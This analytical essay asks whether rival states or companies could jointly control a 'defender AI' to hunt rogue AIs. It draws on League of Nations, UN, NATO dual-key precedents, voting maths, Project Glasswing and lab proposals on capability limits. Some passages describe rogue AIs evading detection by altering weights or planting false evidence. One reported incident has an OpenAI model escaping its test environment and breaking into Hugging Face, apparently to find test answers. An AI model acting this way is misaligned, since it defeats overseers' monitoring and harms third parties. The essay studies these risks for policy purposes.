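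The French evidently didn't expect a country under attack to wait for a vote in Geneva, so their plan made an exception for emergencies. If one country bombed another in breach of the rules, the victim could immediately use all its aircraft, including those it had promised to the League, as long as it notified the League.

They were much vaguer about who would order the League's own bombers into action. They asked for guarantees of a rapid decision and a definition of an aggressor, but left the details for later. This was a serious gap, because the League's Council needed unanimity for most decisions. In October 1931 it voted 13 to 1 to call on Japan to withdraw its troops in Manchuria, but Japan cast the one vote against and so blocked the resolution. If the League had owned bombers, Japan might have blocked their use in the same way.

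The plan failed before anyone had to solve this problem. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004) reports that public opinion in Britain and the United States was against new security commitments, and that the British government ignored the plan. According to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, the German delegation complained that the plan contained no disarmament and called it "a beautiful fable lacking a moral". The Treaty of Versailles had also forbidden Germany an air force, so Germany had none to contribute and would have faced a League force made up largely of its former enemies' bombers.

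It's doubtful that the French meant the offer. Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan, privately called it "real as a tactic" for winning over public opinion. But Davies argues that France made greater concessions than any other country over the whole conference, which collapsed in 1934.

### The forces the United Nations never had

The founders of the United Nations gave the Security Council the power to decide when to use forces supplied by members, so any of its five permanent members could veto their use. Under Article 43 of the Charter, members promised to supply forces when the Council called for them, on terms to be set in later agreements. Article 45 added air units that members would hold ready for urgent action. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, points out that a country outside the Council would also have had a right to take part in decisions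 about using its own troops.

No country ever signed such an agreement. In 1947 the military chiefs of the five permanent members agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles, but split over how much each country should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted all five to supply equal forces. The others preferred "comparable" contributions, so that one country might send more ships and another more soldiers. The Soviet Union feared that this would favour the West. The United States objected that requiring equal shares would make it harder to get contributions from countries with smaller armed forces.

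The draft in the United Nations' *Article 43* shows that they disagreed about much else too. The Soviet Union wanted each country to keep its contingent at home between operations, while the United States, Britain and China would have let a country base its contingent anywhere it had legal access. France and China wanted the right to take their forces back in self-defence or a national emergency, but the other three refused. The Council stopped discussing the draft in July 1947, although it stayed on the Council's list of business for another 50 years.

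The five agreed more easily about command in the field. Each contingent would keep a national commander, who could speak directly to his government about anything. State B would want its engineers on a shared defender to have the same right. But a contingent that disliked its orders could also stay in its barracks, and a single AI system has no national contingents that could refuse in this way.

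Since 1947 the Council has instead authorised coalitions of willing countries, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. It could do so in Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The two sides swapped positions in the 1990s, when Russia became the keenest permanent member on finally creating the Article 43 forces, while the United States and Britain held back. States seem to like a common force best when they are too weak to act alone, so A will probably be less interested in joint control the further ahead it gets.

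### Two keys, and a fleet with many owners

The United States and its allies shared control of some nuclear missiles. From 1959 to 1963 Britain had American Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key, so either government could prevent a launch. The United States made similar arrangements with other allies, and kept custody of the warheads. In November 1965 the White House repeated that nobody could use the warheads without the president's specific authorisation. The statement appears in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018).

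Dual keys worked reasonably well because the two governments had the same enemy and the same goal. But custody of the bombs was sometimes weaker than it sounded. In 1960, visiting American officials found a single young sentry with a rifle guarding allied aircraft that stood ready with American nuclear bombs. Partly as a result, the United States fitted its bombs with electronic locks.

But the second key reassured only the ally who held it, not the Soviet Union, which was the target and had no key. The dual-key missiles in Turkey worried Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, enough that John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. If A shares its defender with a friendly state C and each has a key, B has no key and the same reason to worry as Khrushchev did.

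The Multilateral Force would have gone much further than dual keys. The United States proposed it to NATO in December 1960, and it grew into a plan for 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles, at a cost of $5 billion. Several allies would own the fleet together, and each ship would have a crew from several countries, so that no government could withdraw a ship or use it alone. The United States hoped this would keep West Germany from wanting its own nuclear weapons.

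Nobody settled who could fire the missiles. According to a March 1963 press report, Papers Past's *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals*, every participant would have a veto. In June 1964 Britain's defence secretary told Parliament that the question was still open but that he assumed the Americans would have a veto (Hansard, 1964). By December 1965, according to a New York Times article that NATO reprints, a launch would have needed approval from the American president and at least two other leaders, but nobody had yet devised the system for this.

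The American veto was the hardest part. Keeping it meant the allies would be paying for missiles they still couldn't fire without American permission, but giving it up meant West Germany might one day help launch a nuclear attack that Washington opposed. West Germany expected to pay 40 percent of the cost. Its defence minister talked openly of persuading the United States to drop any special veto once the fleet existed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF*.

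The mixed crews were less of a problem. Sailors from several NATO countries served together on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965. But Britain grew more hostile to the fleet, the American military was unimpressed, and members of Congress wanted to protect atomic secrets. The plan ended in December 1965, when the American and West German leaders met and issued a statement that didn't mention it. A year later NATO created a group in which allies could discuss nuclear policy without controlling any missiles.

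### How Moscow saw the fleet

In public the Soviet Union condemned the Multilateral Force as a way of giving nuclear weapons to West Germany. *The Warsaw Pact and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Selvage 2001) uses East European archives to show that Khrushchev was more flexible in private. In October 1963 the Soviet foreign ministry told Poland that it was willing to sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons even if the treaty did not ban joint fleets, as long as the United States promised to keep the weapons out of West Germany's direct command. Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to put pressure on China, which was building a bomb. He also seems to have accepted the American argument that a shared fleet would keep West Germany from building its own bomb.

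Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, was appalled and warned Khrushchev that West Germany's large contribution would make it the second power in NATO and allow it to practise "nuclear blackmail". In October 1964, Khrushchev fell from power and China tested its first nuclear bomb. After that, Soviet leaders adopted Gomułka's view that a treaty should ban the fleet.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. American and Soviet negotiators chose wording that left room for NATO's existing arrangements, in which the United States kept custody of the warheads. Moscow could therefore apparently tolerate dual keys, which required the United States, a government it already knew how to deter, to approve every launch. It was much more worried about a jointly owned fleet whose voting rules might change. B would have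 the same worry about a shared defender, and a veto would offer little protection if the other members could vote to abolish it.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Under a threshold rule, the defender acts if at least *k* of *n* members approve. If each member approves with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that the defender acts is

*P*(act) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

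where the sum runs from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of *n*.

In an invented example, five members each approve 90 percent of the time in a real emergency and 20 percent of the time in a false alarm. If three votes are enough to act, the chance of acting in a real emergency is 99.1 percent, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three members approve (7.3 percent), exactly four approve (32.8 percent), and all five approve (59.0 percent). The last column of the table shows the results if one reluctant member approves only 30 percent of the time.

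| Votes needed out of five | Chance of acting in a false alarm | Chance of acting in a real emergency | The same, with one reluctant member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5.8% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Four | 0.7% | 91.9% | 74.4% |
| Five | 0.03% | 59.0% | 19.7% |

Judged only on real emergencies, a simple majority looks best, because it almost always acts when it should and one reluctant member makes little difference. But it would also act on some false alarms, which may be far more common than real emergencies. With 100 false alarms a year, a majority rule would needlessly send the defender into somebody's computers about six times. If one of those intrusions were into B's missile-warning network, the result could be worse than many rogue AIs.

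The formula also assumes that members vote independently, which rivals and their allies rarely do. If two of the five always vote with A, the three of them can approve anything, and B's vote can't change the result. The defender would then act in 20 percent of false alarms, the same rate as if A decided alone.

Members may also make the same mistake because they see the same evidence. Suppose a rogue AI plants traces that make one false alarm in ten look exactly like a real emergency, so that each member approves those 90 percent of the time. If each member approves the other false alarms about 12 percent of the time, its overall rate is still 20 percent. But all five would now approve 5.9 percent of false alarms, nearly 200 times the 0.03 percent they would approve if their mistakes were independent. Adding members would do little to fix this. It would help more if B had its own sensors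 and didn't rely on the shared defender's reports.

B's vote also depends on where the emergency is. B might readily approve a search of another member's banks, but it would hesitate if the rogue AI was in B's own defence ministry, where the defender could learn or damage the most. B will therefore want a veto over operations on its own networks. If the joint body needs three votes and one of them has to be B's, the reluctant B in the example would let the defender act in only 29.9 percent of real emergencies. The other members would want the same protection, and if each could veto any operation, every operation would need unanimous approval. These vetoes could keep the defender switched off while a rogue AI spread, unlike the veto that Baruch fought over.

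### Minutes to decide

Even members who trusted one another might not vote quickly enough. If a rogue AI started with 100 copies and doubled that number every ten minutes, it would have 6,400 copies after an hour of debate and about 410,000 after two hours.

In September 2026, two experts, one American and one Chinese, warned that leaders might have only minutes to judge an AI incident. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had both taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes one danger Jiang raised, in which one country's defensive AI, acting much as a defender AI would, responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened.

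Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang wanted to forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare as well. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. They would reduce the risk of accidental war, but would also slow a defender in the places where a rogue AI could do the most damage.

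People can also be slow to answer. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts on the military hotline. According to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Junior officers have little freedom to act before then. A Chinese officer on a joint body might therefore answer an alarm within seconds but be unable to vote until those leaders had agreed, and an American officer might first have to reach the president.

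The members would also have to decide how to count a missing vote. If it counts as a refusal, a rogue AI could block the defender by cutting off a few members' communications. If it counts as consent, one member could cut off another's communications and then use the defender against it. Splitting the key among the members favours treating a missing vote as a refusal, since the defender can't start without enough shares of the key.

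According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that neither side should launch a major operation without involving a human. Shutting down a program on a rented server is probably not a major military action, while entering a missile-warning network probably is, but a defender might do both within a minute. The understanding, as Bessent described it, doesn't specify which country's human has to be involved. If an American officer approved every step that an American defender took in China, the United States would be complying with the understanding, but China would be no safer.

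"Involved" could mean several things. In nuclear command, keeping a human "in the loop" has historically meant that a person checks the information, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. But "involved" could also describe a tired officer who clicks "approve" 200 times an hour. Jiang urged the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they don't use the same phrase for very different amounts of autonomy. This may take some work, since the experts in the dialogue needed to write parallel American and Chinese glossaries to understand each other's terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

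### Agreeing in advance

The members could save time by voting before an emergency on what the defender may do. On civilian networks that each member has listed, they might let it pause any program that matches a known rogue AI or disconnect an infected server from the internet. The defender could not read files or delete anything, and every pause would end after an hour unless the members voted to extend it. This would give them an hour to discuss how to respond while the rogue AI was not spreading, at least on those networks.

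B has less reason to refuse such a list in advance than during an emergency, because it doesn't yet know whose servers the next rogue AI will use. The limits also make mistakes less harmful. A false alarm would interrupt some companies' computing for an hour, though the members should leave out hospitals, where an hour's interruption could kill people. A simple barrier around the defender could enforce the list.

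Such a list would probably fit the Shenzhen understanding, since the actions are small and humans would have chosen them. It would also fit Sisson's and Jiang's proposals if it left out nuclear command systems and the most important infrastructure.

The list's main weakness is that a rogue AI could adapt. If the defender recognises rogue AIs by the digital fingerprints of their weights, a rogue AI could get a new fingerprint by changing a single weight. The members would then need a broader test, such as whether a program behaves like the rogue AI, but that would make it easier for A to claim that some Chinese or Russian program qualifies. A rogue AI could also move to networks that aren't on the list. The list would therefore save time against some rogue AIs, but the members would still need a way to deal with the rest.

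### Acting first and explaining later

The members could instead let any one member use the defender immediately, as long as that member reports what it has done and accepts a review. There are precedents for this. Tardieu's plan let a bombed country use all its aircraft once it had notified the League of Nations. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a country under attack can defend itself until the Security Council acts, but it must report to the Council at once.

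This is fast, but it gives up most of what B wanted from joint control, because A could once again use the defender alone. A review could discourage small abuses. For example, if A searched B's banks on a flimsy excuse, the joint body could suspend A's right to act first for a year. But a review would do little to stop the abuse B fears most, which is A blinding B's radars in the opening minutes of a war, because A wouldn't care about losing its voting rights the following month.

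The members could reduce this danger by allowing emergency action only where they can undo it, and by locking the defender after each use until the others have seen the logs. A could then take only one short action without consent. But one action may be all A needs, so the members shouldn't allow emergency action on military networks at all. The Security Council's record is also discouraging, because governments often report that they have acted in self-defence and the Council rarely rules on whether they were right.

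### Each member deciding at home

Each member could instead decide only about computers on its own territory. B would keep its veto where it most fears being the target, but it could no longer stop the defender from protecting everyone else.

Suppose a rogue AI has infected the same number of servers in each of the five countries in the earlier example, and B is again the reluctant one. If each country decides for itself, the defender clears 78 percent of the servers on average, because four countries approve 90 percent of the time and B approves 30 percent of the time. If all five must agree, it clears every server 19.7 percent of the time and none the rest of the time. Separate decisions are a big improvement on average, but the chance of clearing every server is still 19.7 percent, and a rogue AI that survives in one country can spread again from there.

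The other members could respond by blocking traffic from B's infected servers at their own borders. They wouldn't need B's permission, and the blockade would give B a good reason to let the defender in or clean the servers itself. But B might see the blockade as an economic attack, especially if A had been looking for an excuse to impose one.

Territory is also a poor guide to who is affected. An American company may own a server in Singapore that a Brazilian bank is renting. Most countries would not be members of the joint body, and a rogue AI would have good reason to hide in them. A and B couldn't consent on their behalf. If they agreed to send the defender in anyway, a small country could do little to stop them, and it might fear a joint defender more than it had feared A's own.

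B's most secret military networks are a problem under any of these rules. B will probably insist on searching them with its own people and tools, so A will have to take B's word that the networks are clean.

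## Could competing companies share a defender?

Private companies have built the AI systems that come closest to a defender AI, so the first attempt to share one may well be between companies. In some ways they should find this easier than governments would, because a company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, while no court could make a state obey. Competitors have also run important systems together before. For decades, thousands of competing banks jointly owned the payment network Visa, because they all gained from a card that shops everywhere would accept.

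The closest thing to a shared defender so far is Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model that is very good at breaking into software. Anthropic kept control of the model, but about two months later the US government showed that it could overrule the company.

### What companies fear from each other

Unlike Fearon's gunslingers, companies in the same country have a government that can punish a betrayal, and they can usually survive one, so they mostly worry about losing customers and secrets. Suppose X's defender searches Y's data centres for a rogue AI. The defender might see how Y trains its models, and X could copy the method. Y could sue, but it would have to prove where X got the idea, and X might sell the resulting model for years before a court ruled.

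The fear of losing customers was visible before Glasswing began. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell in March 2026 after Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a powerful new model, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Two such companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, joined the project the next month. They were helping to test a model that might replace some of their own products, but staying out would have left them knowing less about it than their competitors.

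Companies guard their secrets even when they invite outsiders in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, extensive access, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Arms inspections involve the same trade-off between openness and security.

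Companies can ease this trade-off by hiring an outside evaluator. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on evidence it couldn't show. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them about as much access as the company's own risk staff. Such an evaluator could check X's defender on Y's behalf without telling Y how it worked. Rival states have much more trouble finding an outsider they both trust.

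### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, unnoticed for 27 years, let an attacker crash any machine running the operating system OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave access to organisations that could repair such flaws before other people had AI that could find them.

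The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. The launch partners included Google, which competes directly with Anthropic in building AI models, but not OpenAI.

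Partners were to use the model for defence, mostly to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. They could also use it to simulate attacks on those systems. They reached it through Anthropic's online service or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The announcement did not offer them the model's weights, a vote on new members, or any right to keep the model if Anthropic decided to withdraw it.

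| Decision | Project Glasswing | Joint control |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anthropic, after discussions with the US government | The members, under agreed rules |
| When to run it | Anthropic at any time, and partners for defensive work | Enough members to meet the threshold |
| Whether to change it | Anthropic | Enough members to meet the threshold |
| Whether to withdraw it | Anthropic, unless the government orders it to | No member alone |

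Glasswing therefore gave companies shared access to a model with one owner, which is close to the arrangement in which state A offers its defender to state B as a service. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's head of information security, said the project let the bank evaluate new AI tools "on our own terms", according to ASIS International. The bank could decide how far to rely on the model but had no control over whether it would remain available.

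The partners may not have minded, because a programmer can check a reported flaw by looking at the code, so they did not have to trust Anthropic or its model very much. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were about to join, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A committee of competitors would probably have moved more slowly.

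A defender that hunts rogue AI would require much more trust, because it acts on other people's machines and its owner may be the only one who can tell what it did there. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects. That could have been a step towards joint control, but Anthropic didn't say that the body would control the model. In October, Anthropic moved the existing partners into one tier of its own expanded access programme.

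### How outsiders reacted

Foreign governments wanted access too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered it to the European Union in early June, after weeks of negotiation. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House warned that the scheme would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

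Companies outside the project had reason to build or buy something similar. A company that can build its own defender within a year has little reason to join someone else's project as a junior partner. *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* (Willing, 2026) describes regulators, banks and rival AI companies racing to respond. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. By December, two of OpenAI's models had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

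A rival state would have found the project more alarming than a rival company did. The announcement said that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were also reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If that is right, Anthropic's partners were using the model to repair software while the US government was using it to attack its adversaries' software, which is a clear example of what B fears from a defender AI.

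### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 Anthropic launched two more models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model, only to the chips used to train one.

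The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to a researcher at Amazon, whose findings reached officials through the company's chief executive. Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner, is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it probably didn't mean to harm the company. But any member of an arrangement between companies could deliberately harm a competitor by reporting its defender to the government as unsafe.

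Anthropic obeyed, but objected that the technique had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It might have had a case in court, since an article in Lawfare argues that it is far from clear whether using a model remotely counts as an "export" under the American rules. But the case could have taken months, and Anthropic's customers had lost access that evening.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Chatham House, all of them were American, but their foreign employees could use it too. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to public use the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026)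 reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. In the same month, under pressure from the administration, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

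### What can a foreign partner count on?

The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so it seems not to have affected the original Mythos Preview, and it lasted only 18 days. A foreign partner could reasonably conclude that Washington had made a clumsy mistake and quickly corrected it. The United States would also have a selfish reason to let its companies help abroad in a real emergency, because a rogue AI that survived in France could spread back to America.

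But the government acted because it feared what people could do with a model that was good at hacking, and it would always have that fear about a defender. When it began to relax the order, it helped American organisations first. The rules since then have been secret. In August the administration reportedly settled a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

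A foreign partner therefore has to rely on both its supplier and the supplier's government. Suppose a European power company thinks that in any given year there is a 95 percent chance that its American supplier will keep a defender running, and an 80 percent chance that the US government will not interfere. If these risks are independent, the chance of uninterrupted protection is 76 percent over one year and 44 percent over three. Even a perfectly reliable supplier would raise the three-year figure only to 51 percent. A better contract with the supplier can't reduce the remaining risk, because it doesn't bind the US government.

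The partner could ask for a copy of the weights, but the government would find it easier to forbid that than to forbid letting a foreigner use a model on an American server, because sending weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. Some customers may turn instead to Chinese companies, several of which publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The June order caused panic in Europe about dependence on American AI and delight among China's open-source developers, according to a Fortune newsletter reposted as MEXC's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026).

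The order settled for state B that an American company couldn't offer joint control independently of state A. A Chinese company would be even less able to defy Beijing. B would have to treat a company's offer as A's offer, unless A had bound itself too.

### From helping a rival to agreeing on limits

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to do far more for a competitor than share access to a model. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would itself have judged whether a rival met these conditions, and if it was about to lose the race, it would have had an incentive to decide that the rival did not.

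OpenAI has never announced that a rival qualified, and it is unclear whether it still considers itself bound by the clause. Its more recent statements put more weight on spreading power. When Sam Altman, its chief executive, published a new set of principles in April 2026, he warned of a future in which a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence, TechRadar reported. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November, adds that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Putting OpenAI's staff and computers behind a rival would have concentrated power a great deal, and the clause wouldn't have given OpenAI a share in controlling the result.

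The Frontier Model Forum is more modest. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and potentially dangerous capabilities. The agreement resembles a warning line between governments. If a model escaped from one company, the others could learn what to look for, but they gained no power over one another's systems.

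In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies also agree on limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They said that when an AI agent got out of a test environment in September, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time and lost ground to competitors as a result.

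The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score usually means a more capable model. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Companies can't simply compare their scores, because each divides text into pieces, called tokens, in its own way. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total error of 1,000. If one company divides the page into 1,250 tokens and the other into 2,000, their errors per token are 0.8 and 0.5, so the second company would seem much closer to a limit of 0.4.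 They could fix this by dividing the error by the number of letters instead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with relying on this one. The first is that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to write code and solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. These numbers appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

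Kaplan also thought that a company could worsen its score with almost no effort and without weakening its model. He worried that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. He wanted companies to also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

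The two companies were arguing about how to measure models, which takes much less cooperation than running one together, but each had published figures that it would normally hide from the other. An agreed limit could also complicate the case for a shared defender. A defender probably has to be at least as capable as the rogue AI it is used against, so if a company outside the agreement lost control of a stronger model, the members might have no defender able to stop it.

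### Would competition law allow it?

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar rule. Courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to build models above a certain level of capability, a customer could complain that they were agreeing to withhold a better product.

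Competing companies that share a defender might not be able to use safety as a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defense because defendants cannot argue that competition itself is unreasonable.

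A shared defender should be easier to justify, because its members could still compete on everything they sell. The risk is that they would exclude other competitors. Visa's member banks had a rule against issuing American Express or Discover cards, and American courts struck it down in the early 2000s. If a few large AI companies kept a defender to themselves, and customers began to avoid companies without one, smaller competitors would have a similar complaint. The members could reduce this risk by protecting any company that met published security standards and paid a fair price.

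Companies have other ways to stay within the law. American regulators said in 2014 that competition rules should not stop companies from sharing genuine cybersecurity information, and much of what the Frontier Model Forum does falls into that category. A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A 1984 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms instead of condemning it outright.

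Each company could also adopt the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. This is safer legally, because the Sherman Act's ban covers agreements and a company may slow down on its own. But a limit that any company can drop is a weak commitment, and the more the companies do to strengthen it, the more it looks like an agreement.

Legislation would avoid that problem, since companies that obey a statute are not colluding. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed principles for such legislation, including a speed limit on AI development. An American law would not protect the companies abroad, though. In December 2024, during a dispute over American chip restrictions, China opened a competition investigation into NVIDIA, which later became a Glasswing partner. Beijing could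 open similar investigations into the members of a shared defender that it feared.

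## Would separate defenders calm rivals better than one shared defender?

Separate defenders would be harder for any one group to capture than a single shared defender, and one flaw would be less likely to disable them all. But state B would still face a defender that state A could use alone. Plans that keep AI under separate control therefore include other ways to calm B, such as publishing how A's AI works or giving B a way to destroy that AI.

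### What it costs to have only one

If states A and B share a defender and trust each other completely, state C, which isn't a member, may be worse off than when A and B had separate defenders. Before using its own defender to enter C's networks, A had to consider how B would react. Now B has a vote on the operation and may approve it in return for A's vote on something else. C can also no longer gain by setting A and B against each other.

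In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, imagines Vladimir Putin watching American AI pull ahead and worrying that it might find a counter to Russia's nuclear weapons "any month now". A defender shared by the United States and China would probably worry Putin more than an American one. The members could invite Russia in, but they may be least willing to admit the states that fear the defender most.

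A faction might also take control of the shared defender. Splitting the key protects against one dishonest member, but not against leaders who collude to misuse the system. Kokotajlo worries about a world in which "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" control the strongest AI. B's veto protects its government but doesn't protect its citizens. If A's president wanted to find people leaking to newspapers and B's wanted to find dissidents, each could vote to let the defender search the other's country for "rogue" software. Governments with separate defenders could still spy on their own citizens, but a faction that captured one defender would still face the others.

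A flaw in a shared defender would affect every member at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. That was an accident, but a rogue AI that found a flaw in a shared defender could exploit it in every member country on the same day.

In an invented example, a rogue AI has a 10 percent chance of getting past any given defender. If five countries share one defender, there is a 10 percent chance that all five are unprotected. If each has its own, and the defenders' flaws are unrelated, that chance falls to 0.001 percent. But the chance that at least one country is unprotected rises to 41 percent, and one unprotected country may be enough for a rogue AI to survive.

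Separate defenders would have some related flaws, because companies train their models in similar ways. But a commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) doubts that one trick could defeat the defences of every model family, from GPT and Claude to DeepSeek and Qwen. An incident in 2026 also suggests that having more than one monitoring system helps. An OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its test environment and into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. According to 80,000 Hours, Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI. If both companies had relied on the same monitoring system, the model might have evaded detection at both in the same way.

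Separate defenders might also mistake one another for attackers, which is the kind of accident Jiang warned about. With five defenders, there are ten pairs in which this could happen.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a deal called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project puts the date at 2030 without a deal. Plan A doesn't include a shared defender, but if it worked, several countries could each build a defender of about the same strength.

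Companies would have to make their AI research public. They would publish logs of what happens in the data centres where they train models, but not in those that serve customers. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at METR, says outsiders could then see almost everything a company's own researchers see, and run the same experiments. At present METR has to send companies specific questions about risk, which a friend of the researcher compared to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of getting the blueprints.

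Under Plan A, B could look for a hidden loyalty in A's defender by following its training from the first day. Criminals or a rogue AI could also follow the training and learn what the defender looks for, which is why Bengio wanted to keep defensive methods secret. Plan A would keep the weights secret, so nobody could simply copy the defender, but a published training record might still show how to hide from it.

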